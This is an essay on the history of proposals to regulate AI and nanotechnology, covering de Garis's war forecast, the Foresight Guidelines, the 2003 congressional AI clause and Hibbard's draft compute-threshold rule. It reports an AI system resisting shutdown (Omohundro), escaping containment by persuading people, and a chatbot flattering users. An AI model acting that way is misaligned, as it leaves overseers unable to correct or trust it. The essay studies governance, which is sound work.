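De Garis based his estimate of "gigadeath" on a graph of deaths in major wars. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50–100 million, then continued the curve to the late twenty-first century. The arithmetic can be reconstructed from these figures. The toll grew by a factor of 50 to 100 between 1815 and 1945, and the same growth over another 130 years would give 2.5 to 10 billion deaths in a war around 2075.

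Three wars are very little evidence for a trend. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. Starting from 5 million, the same method predicts between 500 million and 2 billion deaths. China's mid-nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion, which killed some 20 million people or more, doesn't fit the curve at all.

Apart from the trend, de Garis only speculated about future weapons, such as molecular machines that destroy human brains or eat all the plants. He could have made a better case from existing nuclear arsenals, since a large nuclear war might kill billions through famine. But that would show how destructive a war over anything could be, and would give no more reason to expect a war over AI.

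### A builder who raised the alarm

De Garis was open about his own position, writing in 2001, "So publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". He said a pure Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with the work, but he wanted humanity to have the choice. Asked whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die as a result, he said his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but his human side found the idea repulsive.

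The candour makes his warning more believable, because he was speaking against his own interests. His timetable is a bigger problem. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he argued that work on artificial brains should continue because they would be too useful to suppress for the next 30 years or so. By then, he argued, the industry would be the largest in the world and almost impossible to stop. A public that followed this advice would make its choice too late to do much about it. He also thought that if the Terrans won the first war, new Cosmists would try again until they succeeded.

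His accounts of a ban are slanted the same way. In them, the public gets the ban it wants, which leads to a police state and then a war, so a reader who believed them would have little reason to vote for a ban.

### How others responded

Finney (1997) compared de Garis's forecast with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Moravec also expected superintelligent machines to move into space, but thought they would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. Finney noted that de Garis was still working on a brain of a million artificial neurons and had "a ways to go before his machines take over". Two years later, in *Artilects & stuff*, another member posted the prediction of billions of deaths, added a winking face and pointed out that readers could join a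 Cosmist or a Terran team.

AGI researchers found de Garis odd but did not shun him. In a profile called *Hugo de Garis*, Ben Goertzel recalled a colleague asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". From 2006 de Garis sat on the advisory board of Goertzel's AGI company, Novamente, according to a wiki biography.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, shared de Garis's fear and warned in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would come to dominate people. He chose the Cyborg answer, and in 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his arm. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, grouped de Garis with Warwick, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that their predictions follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, in which a corrupt age gives way to a perfect one. That pattern does not make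 the predictions false, and de Garis, who called Cosmism a religion himself, would probably not have objected to the comparison.

De Garis later softened his language. De Garis and Halioris (2009) wrote that the debate "has the potential to cause conflict on a global scale" and called for research and discussion to prepare institutions.

### The forecast and the politics of 2026

The first meeting that resembled his conference took place in 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the future of AI. According to Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*, the organisers chose the site because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. Governments, including those of the United States and China, held their first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park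 in Britain in November 2023. They discussed how to manage the risks of advanced AI but did not decide whether to develop it.

De Garis was right that the public would grow uneasy as machines learned to hold a conversation, that people who built AI would be among the first to warn of the danger, and that rivalry between the United States and China would become a standard argument against slowing down. He was wrong about how evenly opinion would divide. When he asked lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, they split between 40/60 and 60/40. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, but people who attend a lecture on artilects are an unusual sample. In a 2025 survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and only 5% favoured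 fast development without regulation. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. These results are closer to his other guess, that most people would side with the Terrans when they had to choose.

There is no world government, no global ban and no war between Cosmists and Terrans. So far, opponents have mostly used ordinary politics and the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. There have also been threats. According to Wired, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices in November 2025 after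 a threat from someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI.

Today's camps look different from the ones he described. A few prominent researchers hold something like the Cosmist view. One of them, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. But the companies building the most advanced systems mostly promise cures and prosperity for humans, and many of their critics would accept the technology if someone could show it was safe. A dispute about how large a risk is and how fast to proceed leaves more room to bargain than one about whether humanity should survive.

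## Nanotechnology rules as a model for AI, 1986–2006

Unlike de Garis, the advocates of molecular nanotechnology thought people could make a dangerous technology safe enough to build. They drafted safety rules decades before they expected to need them. Some of their critics wanted to give up the technology instead. In 2003 the United States Congress took up the argument and put a clause about superhuman AI into a law on nanotechnology.

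### Drexler's assemblers and grey goo

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", roughly bacteria-sized machines with arms that would put molecules into place one at a time. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins from genetic instructions. An assembler would follow a computer program instead and could work with materials that cells cannot handle, such as diamond.

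A single assembler would take too long to build anything large, so in Drexler's original scheme assemblers would first make more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. Drexler calculated that with unlimited raw materials the assemblers would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. A replicator that could feed on plants and soil might therefore consume the living world before anyone could stop it. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

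According to Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Drexler at first kept quiet about his ideas because he feared where they might lead. He then realised that other people could think of them too, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principle decades earlier. Drexler concluded that the responsible course was to steer the technology, and in 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, to do so.

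### The precedent from genetic engineering

Foresight's model was the way biologists had handled recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with tumour viruses and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed it because other scientists feared it might produce an infectious form of cancer. In 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest work, and researchers generally observed it.

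In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to follow strict laboratory procedures and to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, with the tightest precautions for the experiments that seemed most hazardous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. Many private companies also voluntarily submitted their work for review. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up.

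In a 2009 talk, *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, the biochemist James Lewis said he thought Asilomar had succeeded because its organisers stuck to one question that science could answer, which was what kind of containment would make the experiments safe enough. They left out biological weapons, gene therapy, patents and modified food, and people were still arguing about most of those decades later.

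Lewis also noted that in 34 years nobody had documented any harm to public health from recombinant DNA. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause and then accept rules, but because the feared hazard turned out to be slight, it is no evidence that such rules can prevent a catastrophe.

### What the Foresight Guidelines required

The Foresight Guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. Participants included Drexler, Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who became the main author of the later versions. They were still debating whether the draft was ready in April 2000, when a magazine article by the computer scientist Bill Joy made the dangers of nanotechnology widely known. The Foresight Institute released the first public version that June, announcing it in *Foresight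 Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". Reynolds reprinted it with six other principles, including limits on who could obtain the technology. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defined the forbidden machine more exactly, as an autonomous replicator that contains both the machinery to build a copy of itself and full instructions for doing so. A designer can therefore make a replicator safer by leaving out some of the machinery or instructions.

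In a "broadcast architecture", a central computer transmits encrypted instructions to machines that do not store their own, so they stop copying themselves when it stops transmitting. In a "vitamin architecture", the machines need a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature, so any that escape soon run out of it.

The Guidelines also called for replicators that cannot evolve. Bacteria evolve because a small copying error sometimes produces a descendant that survives better. The 2004 version, published by the Foresight Institute, proposed storing a replicator's instructions in a code in which any copying error turns the whole decoded message into nonsense. A faulty copy would then fail to work, leaving no working variants for natural selection to act on.

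The inventor Ray Kurzweil examined the weak points of the broadcast design in written testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). An attacker could alter a machine to store the instructions and pass them to its copies. The designer could give the machine too little memory to hold them, but the attacker could add more. The designer could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but Kurzweil noted that people had easily broken the copy protection on music files. He expected the Guidelines to work against accidents but to be much less reliable against sabotage.

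Jacobstein agreed that a determined adversary could get around most such controls. He thought the world might need an "immune system" of defensive machines to detect and disable hostile replicators, but admitted that someone might reprogram it to attack what it was supposed to protect.

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought replicators were necessary. He and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory full of tiny specialised machines would be simpler and more efficient. According to the Foresight Institute, a machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The 2004 Guidelines therefore advised against using replicators in manufacturing. They also came with scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each point, though self-rating made it easy to inflate the scores.

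### The case for self-regulation

The drafters expected some control to come eventually, and Jacobstein thought the people who understood the technology should shape that control before outsiders did. Reynolds added that professional norms turn every researcher into a potential inspector, who may notice misconduct that an official would miss. Norms can also influence people where the law does not reach. He thought Congress tended to learn about new technologies from alarming news stories and then legislate badly, so it would be useful to have well-considered rules ready.

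However, a university that ignored the recombinant DNA rules could lose its NIH grants, while Foresight had no comparable grants to withhold. Jim Von Ehr, who ran the nanotechnology company Zyvex, saw this gap and proposed in the Foresight Institute announcement that funding agencies, including military ones, require a pledge to follow the Guidelines. Joy suggested making developers buy insurance, and the Guidelines included discounts for those who complied. This resembles Karnow's scheme for AI, in which riskier programs carry higher premiums.

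The drafters were more doubtful about treaties. Inspectors can look for uranium, but molecular manufacturing would use carbon, which is everywhere. Jacobstein pointed out that the treaty banning biological weapons had been violated on a massive scale from the start. He argued that even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology with the 0.01% who ignored it. The group did not endorse a treaty, though Jacobstein acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides.

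The 99.99% argument also counts against a voluntary code, because people who would break a treaty would also ignore the Guidelines. And an imperfect ban can greatly reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of a disastrous accident. The chance of at least one such accident is then about 10% a year. If a ban closes all but ten laboratories, and working in secret makes each of those ten times as likely to have one, the chance falls to about 1%.

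The argument is stronger for deliberate attacks, provided that defence requires the same technology as the attack, because a ban would then leave the defenders without it. If no defence is possible, spreading knowledge of how to build the weapon only increases the danger. The drafters were counting on defence being possible, which nobody could test before the machines existed.

Reynolds also considered restricting nanotechnology to secret military research, as the United States had done with much of its nuclear work. He retold the story of a scientist who wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 asking for a secure safe. The man had left the nuclear programme but done calculations on nuclear weapons in his own laboratory, and was sure the results would count as secret. He had no security clearance and could not get one, so it was illegal for him to possess his own calculations. Reynolds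 thought such a system would work even worse for nanotechnology, because the equipment was cheaper and the knowledge more widespread.

Jacobstein wrote that later versions of the voluntary rules might become law, with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties.

### Joy's call for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which Bill Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He argued that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, which a nuclear bomb cannot do, and that a small group might be able to make them without a large factory or rare materials. He also feared that robots more intelligent than humans would outcompete them.

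Joy proposed relinquishing the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons. Inspectors would verify compliance on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would take something like a doctor's oath and report colleagues who broke it.

Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, accepted most of the diagnosis. He told the House Committee on Science that he often defended Joy against people who thought such machines were impossible. But he thought broad relinquishment was unworkable. Nanotechnology was the result of hundreds of separate efforts to make things smaller, so stopping it would mean stopping nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could do. He thought a ban would also deny treatment to millions of sick people and drive the work underground, where the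 least responsible people would become the experts.

He proposed "fine-grained relinquishment" instead, in which researchers would give up specific dangerous activities and continue the rest of the field's work. His examples were building replicators that can survive in nature and publishing the genomes of the most dangerous pathogens online. Governments would also spend heavily on defences. As evidence that this could work, he cited computer viruses, which programmers had limited to a nuisance with almost no regulation.

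Langdon Winner, a political theorist who testified alongside Kurzweil, objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas new materials and machines could enter people's bodies and the environment. Kurzweil answered, in effect, that deadlier threats would provoke a more serious response. But this assumes that people would survive the first attack and have time to respond, which Drexler's doubling times put in doubt.

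Joy and Kurzweil differed less than their reputations suggest. Joy attended a Foresight session on the Guidelines in May 2000 and commented on later drafts, and Kurzweil supported regulating some work. Bill Hibbard, who soon began drafting rules for superintelligent machines, also opposed an outright ban.

Peterson made a different argument against delay. She told the committee that a molecular manufacturing project started immediately would have to be large, which would make it easy to monitor. As tools improved around the world, later projects could be smaller, faster and better hidden. She suggested that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project in full view of all interested parties, which could succeed in 10–15 years. Like the Singularity Institute, she wanted responsible people to develop the technology first, but she wanted other countries to be able to observe their work.

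### A congressman asks about superhuman AI

The committee held its hearing on 9 April 2003, while considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The briefing paper for members mentioned Joy's essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's new novel about swarms of predatory nanorobots. Most of the discussion was about more ordinary matters, such as whether the tiny particles in sunscreen were safe.

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, raised AI with the witnesses, telling them that "intelligence is the most explosive thing in the universe", since it had produced the nuclear bomb. He said that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb and the need to control its spread. He then asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human, and advised them to pick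 a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it.

Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who studied the environmental effects of nanotechnology, said 45 years, or 2048. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never", and predicted that the public would be deeply distressed to learn that scientists were working towards a successor to the human species. Peterson said 25 to 30 years and was surprised that anyone in Congress had asked.

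Four people made these quick guesses, and only Kurzweil was an AI specialist. Colvin later told another member that she had no crystal ball. Still, the earliest date they gave is 2028, so none of those dates has passed yet. Sherman's question assumed that nanotechnology would lead to superhuman AI, and he cited Kurzweil's idea of copying the design of the human brain, but the AI systems of 2026 came from training neural networks on very large numbers of computer chips.

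The bill as introduced required research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. When the committee revised it on 1 May, Sherman added an amendment on the implications of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). He also tried to reserve 5% of the government's nanotechnology research budget for work on social and ethical questions, but the committee voted that down after a lively argument.

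The bill became law on 3 December 2003. As printed in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), it directs the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that researchers consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme must do this through research, activities at its research centres and regular public discussions. The law suggests citizens' panels for these discussions, as Winner had done at the hearing.

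The law also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to make a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The study was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and the development of AI. The first four items closely resemble those in the Foresight Guidelines.

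### What came of the clause

The clause required the programme to consider superhuman AI but did not forbid anything, and with the 5% amendment gone, the work had no fixed budget. Under the United States Code, the programme must report its total spending on societal concerns each year, but not how much of it goes to AI, so an agency could meet the requirement by studying almost any social effect of nanotechnology.

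The National Science Foundation, a major funder of the research, recorded Sherman's question and the range of answers in its summary of the session, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). In 2008, researchers funded by the foundation brought together groups of ordinary citizens around the country to discuss using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, which addressed the part of the clause about human intelligence. It is unclear whether any agency did comparable work on superhuman AI.

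Sherman raised the subject again in *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), a speech to a healthcare conference. He said the experts at the hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, although Colvin had said 45 and Winner had said "never". He gave his own version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and doubted that such a machine could be kept in a box because, he said, somebody would give it hands in return for a good stock tip.

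He had also urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build computers that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, or at least no "ambition", by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to act on the world to secure survival. To illustrate the difference, he said that his washing machine did not care whether he switched it off, but his pet mouse seemed to. He did not say how DARPA had replied.

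Sherman's proposal was a kind of fine-grained relinquishment for AI. Developers would keep the useful machine and leave out the property that makes it dangerous, as with the ban on autonomous replicators. But while an engineer can check whether a replicator carries its own instructions, nobody in 2007 had a test for ambition in a computer program. Ambition may also be hard to leave out. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

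### How far the rules fit AI

The Guidelines and the Singularity Institute's plan both called for safety to be part of the design from the beginning. Foresight's safeguards limited what a machine could do, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to get the machine's goals right because he expected any such limit to fail against a superintelligence. Unlike a replicator that has run out of its vitamin, a superintelligent AI might persuade a technician to supply what it lacks.

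The broadcast system has a rough equivalent today. A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers can cut off a user, much as the system's operator could stop sending instructions. Once the company releases the model for download, it loses that power, and Kurzweil's point about music files applies.

The two fields also shared people and practices. Kurzweil later joined the Singularity Institute's board, and Robert Freitas, who had written about the legal rights of robots, reviewed the Guidelines in detail. In 2001 the Institute published its own guidelines on Friendly AI. AI researchers held a panel at Asilomar in 2009 and returned in 2017 for the meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles.

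Drexler later worked on AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that developers could provide superhuman abilities through many specialised AI services, without building one general agent that pursues its own goals. He had made much the same move in 2004, when he replaced the self-sufficient assembler with a factory of specialised machines.

Lewis thought the Guidelines had concentrated on the wrong danger. Drexler had recognised by 1988 that accidental grey goo was a distraction, but in 2006 the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt found that nearly half of the Guidelines still dealt with self-replication. Lewis was more concerned about new weapons, mass surveillance and what people would live on if AI and molecular manufacturing did all the work. Rothblatt wanted a treaty giving one international organisation the sole right to produce replicators.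 Kurzweil added that a defensive immune system would itself need to replicate.

Lewis's most useful point for AI concerns replicators that people might want, such as machines that turn asteroids into places to live. He argued that the important question for these is how the intelligence in charge of them behaves, and that controls on the copying mechanism distract from it. The Guidelines offered little help with that question. They were written to guard against a known physical process whose necessary parts could be listed, and nobody has a comparable list for a dangerous superintelligence.

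He also doubted that much serious discussion would take place before most people believed the technology was coming. His prediction has held for AI so far, since governments did not hold a summit on its safety until 2023, after chatbots had made its progress obvious. Molecular manufacturing never reached the point where most people expected it. The National Research Council concluded in its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

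Foresight had hoped that organisations funding nanotechnology would adopt the Guidelines. Jacobstein wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance difficult. His 2006 draft was still the current version when Lewis spoke three years later. Nobody has built the assemblers that Drexler described in 1986, so no developer has yet had to decide whether to follow the Guidelines.

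## Bill Hibbard's draft regulation of superintelligent machines, 2001–2008

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the law should control the goals of superintelligent machines, whereas the Foresight Guidelines limited what dangerous machines could do. He wrote software that displays weather data in three dimensions. He readily admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, but he drafted a rule with a number in it and a plan for catching people who broke it.

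Hibbard first set out the idea in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and thought the law should require them to love all humans unconditionally, much as it requires cars and household chemicals to be safe. He rejected fixed rules of conduct, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he pictured a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them, which a machine that cared about people would have no reason to do.

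### Who would own the largest machines

Hibbard's case for regulation starts with who would pay for the most powerful AIs. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), an attack on the Singularity Institute's plans, he accepted that individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, would have the breakthrough ideas. But he argued that rich organisations would soon get those ideas by reading journals, hiring the researchers or buying the results, and that a government might seize them. The most powerful AIs would then run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than $5,000 desktops. Whoever paid for the computer would choose the AI's values, which meant profit for a corporation and political or military power for a government.

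Hibbard's claim about cost has held up well, since the largest AI data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars. His claim about values is harder to judge. Companies decide how their chatbots behave, but they mostly train them to be useful to customers, who would not pay for a product that openly worked against them. Profit affects the chatbots' behaviour less directly than Hibbard described.

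If Hibbard was right about cost, the build-it-first view was hard to defend, because a small nonprofit could have the best programmers and still lose to an organisation with a bigger computer. But his premise also made it harder to trust a government with AI. His answer was that a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, would have to force elected governments to protect everyone's interests.

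### Prohibit, leave alone or regulate

In May 2003 Hibbard argued about this with Yudkowsky and others on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. His post of 26 May, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), listed three possible policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as Bill Joy had suggested, or allow it without regulation, which Hibbard took to be the position of the Institute and most of the list's members. He favoured the third, which was to allow AI and regulate it.

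Hibbard thought prohibition would fail because people would want the wealth and leisure that AI could bring, and because no point in its development would look like the obvious place to stop. Illegal projects would also become easier as technology improved. He put the probability that leaving AI unregulated would lead to unsafe AI "close to 1.0". He also thought leaving it unregulated was politically impossible, because once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, voters would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power.

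Hibbard didn't derive that probability, but one could reasonably argue for a high one because a single careless institution may be enough. If 20 projects each have an independent 10% chance of building an unsafe AI, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. Regulation then has to restrain nearly all of them, so most of his plan concerns enforcement.

The plan also depended on a gap between the first intelligent machines and the explosive rise in intelligence. Hibbard expected this gap to last years or even decades, because even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to learn good judgment. He wanted regulation to start only once machines showed real intelligence, and thought that regulating in 2003 would be counterproductive. He conceded that regulation would come too late in a hard takeoff.

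One objection was that regulation would slow honest projects and let an outlaw win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, while the government could pay for a safe project out of a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the remaining non-democracies would gradually disappear, though China, now the main rival of the United States in AI, is still not a democracy.

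### The draft rule

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation, and Hibbard posted a draft on 29 May. The central clause of *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a single sentence, covers any machine that does what Hibbard called "learning" and runs at N or more mathematical operations per second. It requires the machine's designers to make human happiness its "only initial reinforcement value".

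"Learning" means that the system's responses to inputs change over time. This excludes most weather models, which run on very fast computers but don't learn. Today, a chatbot company could argue that the rule covered its training computers but not the finished product, because the neural network changes during training but usually stays fixed while customers use it.

A reinforcement value is whatever a learning system tries to increase, such as the score in a video game. Under Hibbard's rule, it would come from a separate program that experts in human behaviour would train to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The AI would then learn to do whatever made people happy.

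The word "only" rules out profit and military victory. It also rules out any concern for the machine's own interests, which Hibbard had called very dangerous in his 2001 column. The word "initial" lets the machine's values grow. In a post of 11 May in the same discussion (Hibbard, 2003), he compared this to a baby who at first loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, but later values many other things about her. He also wanted the people who taught young AIs to face public monitoring and the same screening as people who control major weapons, but he left this out of the draft rule.

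Learning programs that needed more than N operations per second but posed no danger could get individual exemptions, with inspections to check how their owners used them. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

The draft doesn't explain how to add up the happiness of different people. Hibbard had already warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he proposed that machines maximise the happiness of the least happy, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls. He also suggested counting dead people at the lowest possible score, so that a machine would never gain from a death.

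These two proposals conflict. Once anyone has died, the lowest score stays at the minimum whatever the machine does for the living. Hibbard noticed that a living person whose misery nobody could relieve would cause a similar problem. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) has a version that works better, in which unhappiness counts for more than happiness. Each death then lowers the total by a fixed amount, and the machine can still raise it by helping other people.

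Companies now train chatbots in a way that resembles the happiness clause, though no law requires it. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first is trained to score well on those predictions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much, and the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hibbard wanted machines to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction than to immediate pleasure, but a rating given seconds after reading an answer mostly reflects immediate pleasure.

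### A limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second

Hibbard guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, based on the opinions of various experts. He wanted a number high enough to exempt ordinary computing and low enough to cover machines much more intelligent than humans. He linked to a photograph of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer, as an example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would first appear. It could perform 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, 1/25 of N, so the rule would not have applied to any known computer in 2003.

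In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's B200, a single data-centre chip that came into wide use in 2025, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. In the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank scientific supercomputers, it performs about 4 × 10¹³, roughly the speed of the Earth Simulator, and about 25 such chips would be needed to reach N. Hibbard didn't define an "operation", and the chip's rating changes by a factor of more than 50 depending on which arithmetic is counted.

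The speed of one chip is a poor sign of danger, because developers use many thousands of chips like the B200 to train their best models. Faster chips alone don't prove that the 2003 threshold was wrong, since if 10¹⁵ operations per second were enough for superhuman intelligence, every B200 would be potentially dangerous and the rule should cover it. But an agency enforcing that threshold today would have to exempt an enormous number of harmless machines or keep raising the number, and the draft had no procedure for raising it.

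Most current rules count the total operations used to train a model instead of the speed of the computer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second was far stricter. A computer running at that speed would take about 317 years to reach the EU's total, while a cluster of 100,000 B200 chips running at 40% of full speed would take about 31 hours. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, would have taken about ten years to train at Hibbard's limit.

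A developer can stay under a limit on computing speed by training for longer, but this does not get around a limit on total computation. Limits on the total also go out of date, because better methods achieve the same ability with less computing, but the European Commission can change its threshold. The closest match to Hibbard's rule was in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, or 100,000 times N. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

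According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws also use revenue to decide which developers count as "large", and a federal draft would cover only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. A revenue test fits Hibbard's premise about rich owners better than his own speed limit does, although it would miss a well-funded company that had no sales yet.

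### The strict regime

Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could develop non-exempt learning machines above N. His model was the Manhattan Project, which used contractors and pursued more than one design. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design, and the project's huge resources would draw talented people away from illegal work.

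This is close to the prohibition that Hibbard had called impossible, because everyone outside the government project would face a ban. He expected it to work better because designers would have a legal place to work and because, as he added in 2005, regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting illegal ones. He also needed the ban to last only until the safe machines could take over the problem.

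To find illegal projects, the police would look for computers and people. Anyone can buy chips, but few factories can make them. Hibbard proposed that every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000, should check whether it was part of a large cluster working on a single tightly connected problem, and stop if the cluster had no inspection certificate. He took the idea from TCPA, a scheme to build copy protection into chips, although he opposed that scheme.

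Governments could also forbid open sales of chips above N/M and allow only inspected server centres to have them. With M at 1,000, the limit would be 10¹² operations per second, which Hibbard thought was plenty for the graphics and sound that people needed close at hand. The AI section of the chip in Apple's 2023 iPhone Pro performs 35 times as many, so under this limit Apple could not have sold that phone to the public.

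The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original performance limit was about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 300 times Hibbard's, and American buyers could still buy faster chips. Enforcement has been difficult. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known about the diversion. Having few manufacturers makes it easier to control the first sale of a chip, but doesn't help much with resale.

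Researchers have also proposed checks inside the chip. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could save occasional snapshots of the network they were training, so that inspectors could later verify what the owner had done. A 2024 RAND report described chips that would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, which would stop buyers from combining them into larger clusters. This is close to Hibbard's cluster check. The more modest Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. With any such check, the owner has the hardware and can try to alter it, a weakness Kurzweil pointed out in nanotechnology's broadcast design.

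Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on another bill, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company would control the off switch, so the bill relies on it to obey the order, whereas Hibbard's chips were supposed to stop people who disobeyed.

Hibbard relied on informers to find the people. He reasoned that an ambitious AI project needs many skilled workers, and that some of them would take bribes or fall out with their colleagues and report them. This is plausible for a project the size of the Earth Simulator, but much less so for the few programmers the Singularity Institute had in mind.

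Hibbard wanted treaties with other countries to ban military use of learning machines above N, and inspectorates modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. AI inspectors, like nanotechnology inspectors, would have no distinctive material such as uranium to look for. They would have to find out what a computer was being used for, which its owner could change from medical research to weapons design in minutes.

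### Licences and inspectors

In the looser version, the government project would continue, but private projects could also get licences. Inspectors would join the private projects' design teams. The designers would have to convince them that each design complied with the rule, so an inspector who could not understand a design would have grounds to refuse it. Hibbard dismissed the idea that government employees would be too stupid for the job, citing the scientists of the Manhattan Project.

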